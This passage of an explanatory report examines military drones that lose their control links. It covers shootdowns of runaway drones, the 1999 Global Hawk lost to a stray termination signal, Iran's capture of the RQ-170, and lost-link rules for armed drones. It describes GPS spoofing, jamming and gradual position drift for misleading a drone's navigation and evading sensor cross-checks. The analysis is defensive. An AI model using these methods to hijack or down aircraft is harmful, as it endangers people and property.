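The Air Force did publish findings on other drones it lost around the same time. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2010) blames a propeller fault for the loss of a Predator nine days before the Reaper was shot down. A later release with the same title blames pilot error for the loss of another Predator three weeks after the Reaper.

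Drone Wars UK, a British organisation that keeps a database of drone crashes, lists 18 American Air Force losses for 2009. It cites an Air Force investigation for 8 of them, but only a press report for the Reaper. This alone is weak evidence that the Air Force published no investigation of the Reaper's loss, because the database also lacks the published findings on the Predator with the propeller fault. However, the American magazine Guernica also lists the Reaper among losses missing from the Air Force's accident statistics, which covered only crashes investigated under strict rules. Perhaps the Air Force did not count a deliberate shootdown as an accident.

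The reported recovery of control is a useful clue, if it happened. A crew could steer the Reaper into a mountain only if its receiver, flight computer and control surfaces were working at the end. That would make a complete failure of the control module, like the probable cause of the Predator crash in Turkey in 2017, an unlikely explanation. Several others would remain:

- The Reaper might have been flying an outdated emergency mission whose first leg led towards the border.
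- Its lost-link procedure might never have started, for example because the aircraft still detected an uplink while ignoring the crew's commands.
- Its software might have abandoned a valid route, as the Fire Scout's did a year later.

An outdated route would be the crew's mistake, while the other two would be faults in the aircraft. Commanders could have compared the Reaper's track with its stored route, and they would have had little reason to fire if they expected it to turn before the border. Their decision to fire therefore suggests that they did not expect it to turn, or did not trust it to, but does not show which fault was responsible.

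It is also unclear how the crew could have regained control after the Reaper lost its engine. At Nogales in 2006, a Predator B with a stopped engine shut down its satellite link to save battery power. If the Reaper did the same, only a crew with a line-of-sight antenna could have steered it. Or the Air Force's Reapers may have had enough battery power to keep the satellite link running.

### What a shootdown requires

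To shoot down a runaway drone, an air force has to find it, get a fighter within range, authorize the pilot to fire, and do all this while the drone is over empty ground. A drone flying at 300 km/h towards a border 100 kilometres away will reach it in 20 minutes.

The crew spends some of that time working out that the drone is a runaway, because a drone that has just lost its link may still be about to turn for home. Under the timings that the FAA's researchers recommended, it might fly straight for six minutes first, covering 30 kilometres at 300 km/h. A crew that knows exactly when the aircraft should turn can raise the alarm as soon as the aircraft fails to do so, which is another reason to keep the emergency mission simple and up to date.

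The aircraft can also be hard to find. An electrical failure may disable its transponder as well as its link, leaving controllers to locate a small aircraft by radar alone. Controllers could not find the Predator that vanished in July 2011.

Next, a fighter has to catch up. Suppose it flies at 900 km/h from a base 100 kilometres behind the drone. It gains 10 kilometres a minute, so the chase takes 10 minutes if the fighter takes off as soon as the drone's link fails. Each minute of delay costs 90 seconds, because the drone also moves 5 kilometres farther away. The time from the lost link to the interception is

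t + (d + Vt)/(F − V)

where t is the delay before take-off, d the initial distance between the fighter and the drone, V the drone's speed and F the fighter's. For the fighter to reach the drone before the border, it must take off within 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If commanders wait six minutes to see whether the drone will turn, they have 40 seconds left.

That calculation leaves no time to identify the drone, line up and fire. If the base is 200 kilometres behind the drone instead of 100, a fighter that takes off immediately will catch it only at the border. A fighter already on patrol therefore has a much better chance than one on the ground.

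Getting approval to shoot down a drone also takes time, because the people who can approve the destruction of a multimillion-dollar aircraft will want its crew to keep trying to regain control. Hartnett's description of the 2009 order suggests that this happened then. Commanders can save time by launching a fighter before they decide whether to use it, as they reportedly almost did for the Fire Scout. They can also agree beforehand that the pilot may fire once the drone reaches a set line short of the border.

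Whoever sets the line has to allow for where the wreckage will land. A drone can glide after its engine stops, and the one at Nogales stayed up for about 17 minutes. Even at 150 km/h, an aircraft would cover more than 40 kilometres in that time. A drone damaged by a missile would probably come down sooner but could still cross a nearby border. If the later account of the 2009 incident is correct, steering the Reaper into the mountain may have done as much as the missile to keep it inside Afghanistan.

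In March 2022, nobody stopped a Soviet-era Tu-141 reconnaissance drone that crossed several European borders and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after 2021 crash*. Russia and Ukraine both denied responsibility. It is unknown whether the drone had lost a control link, but its flight shows how far a stray aircraft can travel, even through heavily monitored airspace.

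### The target drone over Los Angeles, 1956

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a target drone from Point Mugu, California, for a missile test over the Pacific. The drone was a converted Hellcat, a Second World War propeller fighter. It soon stopped responding to commands and began a gentle climbing turn towards Los Angeles.

The Navy had no suitable aircraft available, so it called an Air Force base 5 miles away. Two F-89D Scorpion jets took off and caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet. The drone passed over Los Angeles and then circled over a smaller town, while the crews waited for it to reach open country.

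Each jet carried 104 unguided rockets and no guns. A computer was supposed to aim and fire the rockets, but a design flaw stopped it from launching them. The crews switched to manual firing but had nothing to aim with, because the Air Force had removed the gun sights when it installed the computer. They fired all 208 rockets at the drone and failed to bring it down. A few glanced off its underside without exploding.

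The rockets armed when fired and exploded when they hit the ground. They started brush fires that burned 1,000 acres and took 500 firefighters two days to control. In the town of Palmdale, fragments went through houses and a garage. One rocket destroyed a utility truck shortly after two men got out to eat lunch. Nobody died. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting three power cables on the way down.

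The attempt to stop the drone did far more damage than the drone itself. The Air Force may still have been right to try, since the drone kept turning and might have run out of fuel over Los Angeles. But commanders deciding whether to fire need to compare the likely damage from the runaway with the damage from weapons that miss.

The link was clearly lost, because the controllers were sending commands and the drone did not respond. The cause is less certain, and either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver might have failed.

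### The Bayraktar over Kyiv, 2023

Ukraine shot down one of its own drones, a Turkish-made armed Bayraktar TB2, over Kyiv on 4 May 2023. According to the Ukrainian Air Force, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023), the TB2 lost control during a scheduled flight at about 20:00, and commanders ordered mobile fire groups (vehicle-borne air defence teams) to destroy it before it could cause harm.

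According to The Aviationist (2023), air defences fired at the TB2 for 15 to 20 minutes before bringing it down, about as long as the whole flight to the border in the example above. Because the TB2 was over a city, the gunners had more time than they would have had near a frontier, but any shot that missed could hit someone on the ground.

Ukrinform's *Air Force tells what drone Ukrainian forces shot down over Kyiv* links to two headlines about fires in the city. Falling drone debris caused one fire and probably caused the other. This debris may not have come from the TB2. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* reports that Russia was also launching strikes on Kyiv at the time.

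The attacks made it harder for observers to tell what had happened. Before the Air Force issued its statement, people sharing photographs and videos of the shootdown disagreed about whether Ukrainian troops had fired on their own drone by mistake or destroyed a Russian Korsar, which looks similar.

The aircraft was certainly shot down, but it may not have lost its link. The only evidence that the crew had lost control is the Air Force's own statement, and an air force might prefer that explanation to admitting that its gunners had made a mistake. Even if the statement is accurate, the link may still have been working, since a damaged wing surface or a failed flight computer can also make a crew lose control. In Espreso's *Air Force comments on shooting down Ukrainian Bayraktar over Kyiv*, the Air Force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, says that experts were still trying to find out why the aircraft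 had become unmanageable. The Air Force had called a technical malfunction the probable cause.

Ukraine also shot down two of its own TB2s in 2023 after their operators lost control, according to Drone Wars UK. Another Ukrainian TB2 went off course in May 2022 and crashed off the coast of Romania.

### The S-70 over eastern Ukraine, 2024

In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth attack drone still in development, over eastern Ukraine. The usual explanation is that its operators had lost control of it and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. This is plausible, but people have mostly inferred it from the shootdown, which does not establish whether the link failed, the aircraft malfunctioned or the fighter pilot made a mistake. Of the four shootdown cases, this one provides the weakest evidence of a lost link.

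The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. If the purpose was to protect the drone's technology, the pilot fired too late or the drone was already in the wrong place, because a missile that stops a drone still leaves plenty of debris for an enemy to study.

### The Global Hawk destroyed by a test signal

An onboard termination system removes the need for a fighter to shoot down a runaway drone. It can also destroy an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it, as happened to a Global Hawk on 29 March 1999.

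The aircraft was on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, with an F-16 flying alongside to observe. According to Mark Thompson in Time magazine, the F-16's pilot saw the drone roll onto its back at 400 miles per hour, dive and smash into the desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral. These were the correct steps for deliberately ending a flight, but nobody had meant to end this one.

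Another team, more than 250 kilometres away at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, was testing a termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. The aircraft received the test signal and carried out the command. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft was working normally and had received both the arm and destruct commands from a range that was not involved in the flight. The aircraft came down in a restricted area and injured nobody. The loss was $45 million.

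Norris explains in Flight International how the system was supposed to prevent this. The aircraft received a continuous monitoring tone and would return to land automatically if the tone stopped. A second tone armed the termination system, and a third signal kept the armed system from activating. The Global Hawk was banking when the Nellis signal arrived, and the manoeuvre briefly cut off the third signal.

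The source of the protective signal is unclear. In its later report on the investigation, Flight International said that none of the termination transmitters at Edwards was operating during the flight. The aircraft was crossing a neighbouring range run from China Lake, and the signal may have come from there.

The ranges had followed their rules. The Air Force required operators to coordinate frequencies only within one area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas. That may have been adequate for low-flying aircraft, but not for a Global Hawk. Over flat ground, an aircraft above about 12,000 feet can receive a signal from a ground transmitter 250 kilometres away. At 66,000 feet, the highest altitude the Global Hawk had reached in testing, it could receive one from about 580 kilometres away.

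### Failing when needed, or working by mistake

A termination system can fail to stop a runaway aircraft, or it can activate by mistake on a healthy one. Making the system easier to trigger reduces the chance that a runaway will escape but increases the chance of an accident like the one in 1999.

Even rare accidental activations can destroy many healthy aircraft, because almost every flight is healthy. Suppose a fleet makes a million flights and 1 in 10,000 becomes a runaway, so there are 100 runaways. If the termination system fails 1 time in 100 when needed, it stops 99 of them. If it also activates by accident on 1 in 10,000 healthy flights, the fleet loses about 100 healthy aircraft to stop 99 runaways.

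Whether that trade-off is justified depends on what the runaways would have done. Most would probably have crashed in open country, so the system would have roughly doubled the losses for little benefit. If they were flying near large cities, stopping 99 of them could justify losing 100 aircraft. But accidental terminations can also kill people, because the aircraft comes down wherever it happens to be.

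### Two-step commands

One remedy is to require two commands, one to arm the system and one to activate it. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring by accident during a flight, both will occur on 1 flight in 100 million. But the system will now fail if either command doesn't get through. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of not getting through, the crew will be unable to stop about 1 runaway in 50. In the invented fleet, accidental losses would almost disappear, but one more runaway would escape.

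The calculation depends on the two accidents being independent, and in 1999 they were not. The Global Hawk already had separate arm and destruct commands, but the same transmitter sent both as part of the same test. Two-step commands protect against random interference and an operator pressing the wrong switch, but much less against a complete and correctly formed command from the wrong ground station.

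### Authentication and frequency coordination

Thompson reports that the Global Hawk could not distinguish between the signals from the two stations. Authentication would let it do so. The ground station would attach a code to each command, calculated from a secret key that only it and the aircraft had. The aircraft would repeat the calculation and ignore any command whose code did not match. Including a number that changed with each command would stop an enemy from resending a recorded command.

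The key would have to be different for each aircraft, or preferably for each flight. The Nellis team was also preparing to fly Global Hawks, so its test command would still have been valid if they had all shared one key. With separate keys, however, a technician could load the wrong one before take-off. The aircraft would then reject a genuine termination command, and nobody might notice until the command was needed. Crews can reduce this risk by checking the key on the ground with the engine and control surfaces disconnected from the termination system.

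Frequency coordination is simpler because it requires no new equipment on the aircraft. Ranges within radio reach of one another can use different termination frequencies or avoid testing a transmitter while another range has an aircraft in the air. They have to coordinate based on how far away the highest-flying aircraft can receive signals, not on the boundaries of their own airspace. Coordination would probably have prevented the 1999 crash, but it depends on every range knowing about every relevant flight, and it offers no protection against an enemy.

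Colonel Craig McPherson, who directed the Global Hawk project, told Flight International that the Air Force had modified its "flight termination approach" to prevent a similar incident. It is unclear from his statement whether that meant new codes, different frequencies or better coordination.

### Ending the flight without a command

Even an authenticated command is useless if the aircraft cannot receive it. A separate receiver with its own antenna and battery would help when the main link fails, but an enemy could jam it too. The aircraft may therefore need to end its flight automatically, as the Army's Shadow does by opening its parachute after an hour without a link.

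A Predator did this over Iraq on 22 February 2009, about seven months before the Air Force shot down the Reaper. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) attributes the crash to an electrical failure in the primary control module, which cut off all communications. The aircraft then began a stored termination routine, which stopped the engine and put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin. It crashed north-east of Joint Base Balad without injuring anyone. The module cannot have failed completely, because the aircraft still carried out the routine.

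Air Combat Command's short summary does not explain why the Predator ended its flight instead of flying its emergency mission. The routine may have prevented a runaway, or it may have needlessly destroyed a $4.5 million aircraft that could have flown home. The spin began wherever the aircraft was when the fault occurred, so it was partly luck that nobody was injured.

No published account of the Reaper shootdown mentions a termination system, either automatic or commanded. A rule that ended the flight a set distance before the border could have stopped the aircraft without a fighter, if it ran on equipment separate from whatever had failed and had the aircraft's correct position. An aircraft with a false position might cross the border without triggering the rule, or shut down its engine over a friendly city.

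## Finding the way home, and Iran's capture of the RQ-170

To fly home after a lost link, a drone needs an accurate position, the right destination and a way to land. The Reaper lost in May 2017 had an old route stored on board. An aircraft with the right route but a wrong position can go just as badly off course, and its readings will look normal. If its computed position is 100 kilometres east of its true one, it will end up 100 kilometres west of its base.

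Iran says it captured the RQ-170 in 2011 by creating this kind of error, while American officials say the aircraft malfunctioned. Judging between the two accounts requires some knowledge of how a drone finds its position.

### Satellite and inertial navigation

Most military drones use GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Its satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up and broadcast precise time signals (WTOP News, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). The drone's receiver converts each signal's travel time into a distance. It has to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres.

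An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. It measures every acceleration and turn since a known starting point and adds them up, but its small errors also accumulate, which engineers call drift. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at² after t seconds. An error of 0.0001 m/s² gives 18 metres after 10 minutes and 72 metres after 20. The growth is less steep over several hours, and a good aircraft system typically drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour.

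Many aircraft combine the two. GPS corrects the inertial drift, and software called a Kalman filter weights each source by its expected error.

GPS satellites transmit an open code for anyone and an encrypted one for authorised military users. An enemy can imitate the open code because its pattern is public, but would need the secret key to imitate the encrypted one. Without the key, an enemy can still jam the encrypted code with noise, and may also mislead a receiver with repeaters, which pick up genuine signals and rebroadcast them. The US Air Force's scientific advisers mentioned repeaters as a threat to drones in April 2011, according to UAS Vision.

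### What is known about the loss

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed stealth drone made by Lockheed Martin. It has a batwing shape and flies at around 50,000 feet. A US government source said in a wire report carried by Dawn (2011) that the one Iran captured was on a CIA mission.

Iran announced the capture on 4 December 2011. The NATO force in Afghanistan responded that the aircraft might be one that had gone missing over western Afghanistan late the previous week, after its operators lost control of it (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011)). On 8 December, Iranian television showed a largely intact aircraft with a dent in its left wing. Four days later, President Obama said the United States had asked for it back.

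Accounts disagree about when the aircraft came down. Officials quoted in Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) said they lost contact on 29 November, US time. That was a Tuesday, which does not fit the description "late last week". Other accounts give 4 or 5 December, probably because Iran made its announcement then. The 29 November date is the most specific and appears in later reporting on the CIA's review. If it is correct, Iran waited about five days to announce anything.

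### The Iranian engineer's account

The fullest Iranian version comes from an unnamed engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He belonged to one of the teams studying the captured aircraft, and the article does not say that he took part in the capture. He described four steps:

1. Iranian specialists jammed the control link.
2. The aircraft fell back on its autopilot.
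3. The specialists fed its GPS receiver false positions.
4. It landed by itself in Iran, at a place that its computer took to be its base in Afghanistan.

Iranian television had hidden the aircraft's underside behind banners. The engineer said the landing had damaged the underside because the chosen site's altitude differed from the home base's by a few metres.

The article says that the specialists "reconfigured the drone's GPS coordinates", by which the engineer must have meant that they falsified its position. Changing the stored destination would have required commands that the aircraft accepted as genuine, and he said they had not needed to crack its control signals.

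This was not Iran's first explanation. Iranian officials had earlier claimed to have shot the aircraft down.

### How well the account holds up

Jamming the link is the easiest part to believe. The Air Force's advisers had described the equipment for jamming commercial satellite links as widely available. Current and former American officials said in a wire report carried by Dawn that jamming was unlikely because the control system was highly encrypted and used a direct link to a satellite. Encryption stops an enemy from forging commands but not from jamming them. The satellite link is a better objection, because an antenna pointing up at a satellite receives less from a jammer on the ground.

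Iran would also have needed to know roughly where to find a stealth aircraft. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) suggests that Iran might have stepped up jamming around its uranium enrichment sites. This would solve the problem, but it is speculation.

Falsifying the position is much harder. Richard Langley, a GPS specialist at the University of New Brunswick, described one way Iran might have done it in *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, a Wired article reprinted by UAS Vision. If Iran had jammed the encrypted signals, the receiver might have switched to the open ones, which are much easier to imitate. This would have worked only if the designers had allowed the receiver to switch. The Daily Beast reports that American drones apparently carried civilian GPS devices as a backup, but it is unclear whether the RQ-170 would have used one to navigate.

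The inertial system is another obstacle. An analyst quoted in *Tale of RQ-170 Hijack In Doubt as Told in Tehran* (Fulghum, 2011) said that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors and used GPS to correct them. If GPS suddenly gave a very different position, the Kalman filter would reject it as faulty.

A gradual change might get past the filter. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory warned in 2003 that an attacker could start from a target's true position and slowly lead it away. But Iran said it captured the aircraft near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. For the aircraft to treat that site as an Afghan base, as the engineer's account requires, its computed position must have been wrong by at least that distance. If the error grew by 10 metres per second, it would take more than six hours to reach 225 kilometres. A faster change would be easier to detect.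 Throughout the attack, Iran would also have had to keep its false signals on an aircraft designed to be hard to track.

It is also unclear whether the RQ-170 would have tried to land, because its lost-link procedure is secret. The Aviationist says the drone was meant to circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out. Loren Thompson, an analyst who also consulted for Lockheed, said it would return to its base and land. Automatic landing was possible at the time, because Global Hawks did it.

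Even with automatic landing, the site would have had to closely resemble the home base. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) notes that the runway's direction and surrounding obstacles matter as well as its altitude. Todd Humphreys, a GPS researcher at the University of Texas, called the engineer's explanation of the damage "nonsense", because anyone able to spoof the aircraft so precisely could also have controlled its altitude. The damage could have come from a hard landing that collapsed the undercarriage, or from a glide onto open ground with the wheels up.

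The strongest objection to the idea that Iran chose the landing place is that Iran took days to find the aircraft, according to Fulghum's sources. However, these sources were unnamed Americans, and Iran might have found the aircraft at once and kept quiet while its engineers examined it.

### The American account

American officials agreed that the aircraft had malfunctioned but gave different accounts of how. A Pentagon spokesman ruled out "hostile activity of any kind", according to Good Morning America. Officials and engineers cited in the Government Executive article thought the navigation system had probably failed. Others said privately that the aircraft had lost its link, run out of fuel and crashed (The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*).

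One argument for a malfunction was that the RQ-170 would have flown home if a lost link had been its only problem. That argument does not contradict the engineer's account, in which the aircraft did carry out its return but ended up in the wrong place. The official denials are also weak evidence. The first statement placed the flight over western Afghanistan, while other officials told the Associated Press that the RQ-170 belonged to a fleet that had spied on Iran for years. Government Executive noted that it was unclear how officials would have known whether anyone had interfered with the aircraft.

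The CIA spent ten weeks reviewing the loss. According to a Fox News report relayed in Iran Times' *US probe says American pilot may have landed drone in Iran*, investigators thought one of the aircraft's three main data streams had sent false information to the drone's operator, who might have landed it in Iran by mistake. A congressional official said the data "was not lining up" and blamed a technical fault, not Iran.

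However, the investigators could not reproduce the fault. Mismatched data can also be a symptom of spoofing, because false GPS signals can make the satellite and inertial positions disagree. The two accounts differ because the operator could have landed the aircraft by mistake only if the link was still working, and in the engineer's account Iran had already cut it.

Those who blame a malfunction also have to explain why the aircraft survived. Thompson had expected Iran to have "a pile of wreckage". After the pictures appeared, Dan Goure, another analyst at the same institute, said the cause must have been either an electronic attack or a fault in the control system (The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*). Some American officials claimed that the aircraft had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

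The aircraft may simply have glided down. A senior military official said early on that it might be largely intact "depending on the glide path" (ABC News, *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran*, 2011). The RQ-170's glide performance is not public, but an aircraft that travels 15 metres forward for each metre it descends would cover about 230 kilometres from 50,000 feet, roughly the distance from the border to Kashmar.

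Drones can come down fairly gently without an engine. In August 2025, a Reaper's engine failed and its crew made a "soft forced-landing" on open ground to preserve the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force. That crew could still choose where to land. The RQ-170 would have needed battery power, a working autopilot and the luck to come down on suitable terrain to land safely by itself. A complete failure of its flight computer or electrical system is therefore unlikely.

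Ordinary inertial drift is also an unlikely explanation. At one nautical mile an hour, drift would take about five days to build up an error of 225 kilometres. If the navigation system was to blame, something much worse than a loss of GPS must have gone wrong.

A malfunction is the more likely explanation because the engineer's account requires several difficult steps to have worked in a row. Jamming might still have played a part. Iran could have cut the link without spoofing anything, leaving the aircraft to circle until it ran out of fuel and glided to the ground. This would explain the damaged belly and the delay before Iran's announcement, but it would not explain why the aircraft failed to head home, unless its procedure was to circle where it was.

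### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The United States has the ground station's records, which should show whether the aircraft's reported position went wrong before or after the link failed. It also has the stored lost-link procedure, which would show whether the aircraft was supposed to land by itself, and the design documents, which would show whether the receiver could switch to open signals.

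Iran has the aircraft, and any data recorded on board could show whether the GPS and inertial positions separated gradually and whether the autopilot lowered the wheels. The amount of fuel left in the tanks would have helped show whether the aircraft came down after a long flight without its link or landed for another reason. Photographs of the untouched site would show whether it came down on a runway.

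Neither the American nor the Iranian government has released enough evidence to settle how Iran captured the RQ-170. The Aviationist (2026) still treats both spoofing and a malfunction as possible explanations, in an article about American strikes that apparently destroyed an Iranian copy of the drone.

### The University of Texas test

In June 2012, Humphreys and his students showed that false GPS signals could take control of a flying drone. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to demonstrate this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified civilian helicopter drone weighing about 10 pounds. It hovered at about 60 feet while a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent imitation civilian GPS signals.

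The false signals made the drone's computer register a movement that had not happened, and the autopilot corrected by moving the drone the opposite way. When the computer registered a climb, the drone descended. In this and other tests at the university, the team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions. A safety pilot stood by to take over because the false signals had left the autopilot unable to hold the drone's position.

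The drone measured its height with an altimeter, but the team still forced it downwards because its software also used GPS readings of vertical speed to estimate height, and false readings distorted the estimate. An independent sensor therefore offers limited protection if the software lets a false signal outweigh it.

The test demonstrated much less than the engineer claimed. The drone relied on civilian signals and was close by, and the team always knew where it was. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash with false signals was easy but controlling it precisely was very hard, partly because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres. They called Iran's claims "highly questionable". Their results make it more believable that spoofing could send a drone off course, but not much more believable that it could produce a controlled landing hundreds of kilometres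 from home.

### When a default delivers the aircraft

If the engineer was right, the RQ-170's return procedure led it to land in Iran. If it circled until it ran out of fuel, its loitering procedure caused the loss. If an operator landed it by mistake, no lost-link procedure was at fault. In each case, nothing on board prevented the aircraft from coming down nearly intact in a hostile country.

A gentle automatic landing is an advantage at home, but in enemy territory it leaves the aircraft intact for whoever finds it. Jamming can trigger the lost-link procedure, so an enemy can wait to jam the link until the aircraft is deep inside its territory. Planners therefore need to know where the aircraft would end up if it lost its link at each point on a secret flight.

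Drones still crash after losing their links over or near hostile territory. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an unspecified number of Reapers had crashed after their communications failed. The official did not say whether Iran had jammed them.

### Self-destruction and erasing data

After the RQ-170 came down, the United States considered sending a special operations team to recover or destroy it, or launching an airstrike on it. Officials rejected these plans because Iran could have treated an attack on its territory as an act of war. An explosive charge on board would have avoided this problem, and Government Executive reports that officials had hoped the aircraft would destroy itself.

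The charge could also go off by accident, killing ground crew or destroying a healthy aircraft, as the false termination signal did to a Global Hawk in 1999. Suppose an enemy would capture one aircraft in every 5,000 flights without a charge, and the charge always works when needed but goes off by accident once in every 10,000 flights. Over 10,000 flights, it would prevent two captures and needlessly destroy one aircraft. Leaving aside the danger to people, the charge is worthwhile if the secrets lost in a capture are worth more than half as much as the aircraft.

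Erasing data is a much better option because an accidental erasure loses only the data. A designer can therefore set it to start sooner, for example after a short lost link over hostile territory. Encrypting all the data makes erasure faster, since the computer needs to delete only the key. But neither method hides the airframe or its radar-absorbing coating.

The RQ-170 had some protection of this kind. Several of its programs would corrupt themselves unless its communications equipment received the right queries, though officials did not know which programs had survived. According to the Fox News report, the drone should also have deleted its intelligence data after a malfunction, but the faulty data stream might have prevented this.

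A false position could also defeat a rule that erases data when the aircraft lands outside friendly territory, because the rule will not run if the computer places the aircraft at its home base. A safer rule would erase the data after any landing unless the ground crew sends an authenticated message within a few minutes. A mistaken erasure would lose some intelligence but would not damage the aircraft.

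### Better navigation

Cross-checking sensors is the simplest defence against spoofing. If the GPS position suddenly departs from the inertial one, the aircraft can ignore GPS and warn its crew. The drone also needs instructions for what to do next, because its inertial position will start to drift. Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring civilian drones over 18 pounds to withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory. They also said detection would be most useful if the drone had a suitable way to fly without GPS.

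A drone can correct inertial drift by comparing the ground below with stored pictures or height maps. Kasper Rasmussen, a researcher who has written about spoofing, told The Daily Beast that a drone could work out its position by recognising two mountains. This method does not depend on satellites, but cloud obscures the camera's view, and the open sea has no landmarks. Radar can measure terrain through cloud, but its transmissions can give away a stealth aircraft.

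Military drones can also use encrypted signals that are harder to jam, and antennas that cancel signals arriving from a jammer's direction. Humphreys noted that drones often carry their GPS antennas on top, where the aircraft partly blocks signals from the ground. He told Congress there was "no quick, easy, and cheap fix" for civilian signals (Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*). He recommended adding a digital signature so receivers could check that a signal was genuine. A signature would not stop jamming, so the drone would still need another way to navigate.

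Researchers have also trained machine-learning software to detect spoofing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) calls this approach promising but warns that there are few realistic examples to train it on and that small drones have limited computing power. The survey recommends that drones change their behaviour when they detect possible spoofing, for example by altering the mission.

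### Drones off course in 2025 and 2026

Nordic and Baltic countries have increasingly warned of Russian electronic interference since 2022, according to WTOP News. Stray drones became a regular problem around the Baltic in 2026, when Ukraine sent long-range attack drones towards Russian oil ports. On 25 March, one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga. By December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times and six had come down there, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Others reached Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. In May, a dispute over Latvia's response brought down its government.

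Ukraine blames Russian electronic interference, and Lithuania's foreign minister accused Russia of deliberately redirecting the drones. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that interference was a likely cause, but that it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones towards NATO countries or just protecting its ports. Estonia's defence minister said mistakes in setting the routes were another possible cause.

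Jamming could explain the incidents without deliberate steering, by preventing GPS from correcting heading errors. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance an error of 3 degrees puts a drone about 50 kilometres off course. These drones were on one-way attacks, so the incidents show what can happen when a drone continues its mission without reliable navigation, not when it tries to return.

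The evidence from 2025 is less clear. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland that September, but they may not have gone off course, and WTOP News describes the incursion mainly as a failure to detect them.

The US Navy's loss of an MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the Global Hawk, on 9 April 2026 is closer to the RQ-170 case. According to The EurAsian Times, the Triton was returning to Italy from a patrol over the Persian Gulf when it turned abruptly towards Iran. United24 Media (2026) reports that the aircraft sent the general emergency code and then 7400, the code for a lost control link. The Navy has confirmed the loss, but the public evidence does not establish the cause.

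The suspicious-looking turn towards Iran appears in public tracking data, which often relies on the position an aircraft broadcasts. False GPS signals could therefore have distorted the track without turning the aircraft.

Joe Buccino, a former spokesman for US Central Command, told Responsible Statecraft that the Triton had probably lost contact with its ground station. He argued that a spoofed aircraft would probably have flown the wrong way and landed safely. But researchers in the Texas test found it much easier to make a drone crash than to control it precisely, so the crash does not rule out spoofing. The 7400 code shows at most that the Triton had lost its link, not why.

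## What an armed drone may do after the link is lost

An armed drone that loses its link needs one default for flight and another for its weapons. Missiles can stay attached without causing harm, while any default for flight carries some risk. A Reaper's crew aims and fires over the uplink, so a Reaper that continues its mission after losing the link would normally carry its missiles unfired until someone regained control.

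An unfired missile can still be a hazard if the aircraft crashes. On 20 April 2009, a Predator carrying one Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, lost its return link and did not come back to base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), a recovery team reached the wreckage the next day, downwind of the aircraft's last reported position. The investigator blamed a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit in the 28-volt power lines.

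If the warhead survived the crash, it may have lain in the open for up to a day. Investigators never obtained the wreckage of the Predator that disappeared near Jalalabad in 2011 carrying a Hellfire missile. Planners of emergency routes therefore also decide, in effect, where unfired missiles may end up. A remote crash site protects people from the falling aircraft but may be hard to guard.

### The American rule on lost communications

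The current public edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

In a semi-autonomous system, software can find and track possible targets, decide when to fire and guide a missile to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but cannot select all tanks of a certain model.

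Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the US Defense Department removed the word "human" before "operator" in the main definition. This changed little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The previous edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012, set the rule on lost links. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not independently select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

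Under that rule, a weapon that lost its link could finish attacking a target that a person had already chosen, but could not move on to a new one. A design that broke the rule could still go ahead if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

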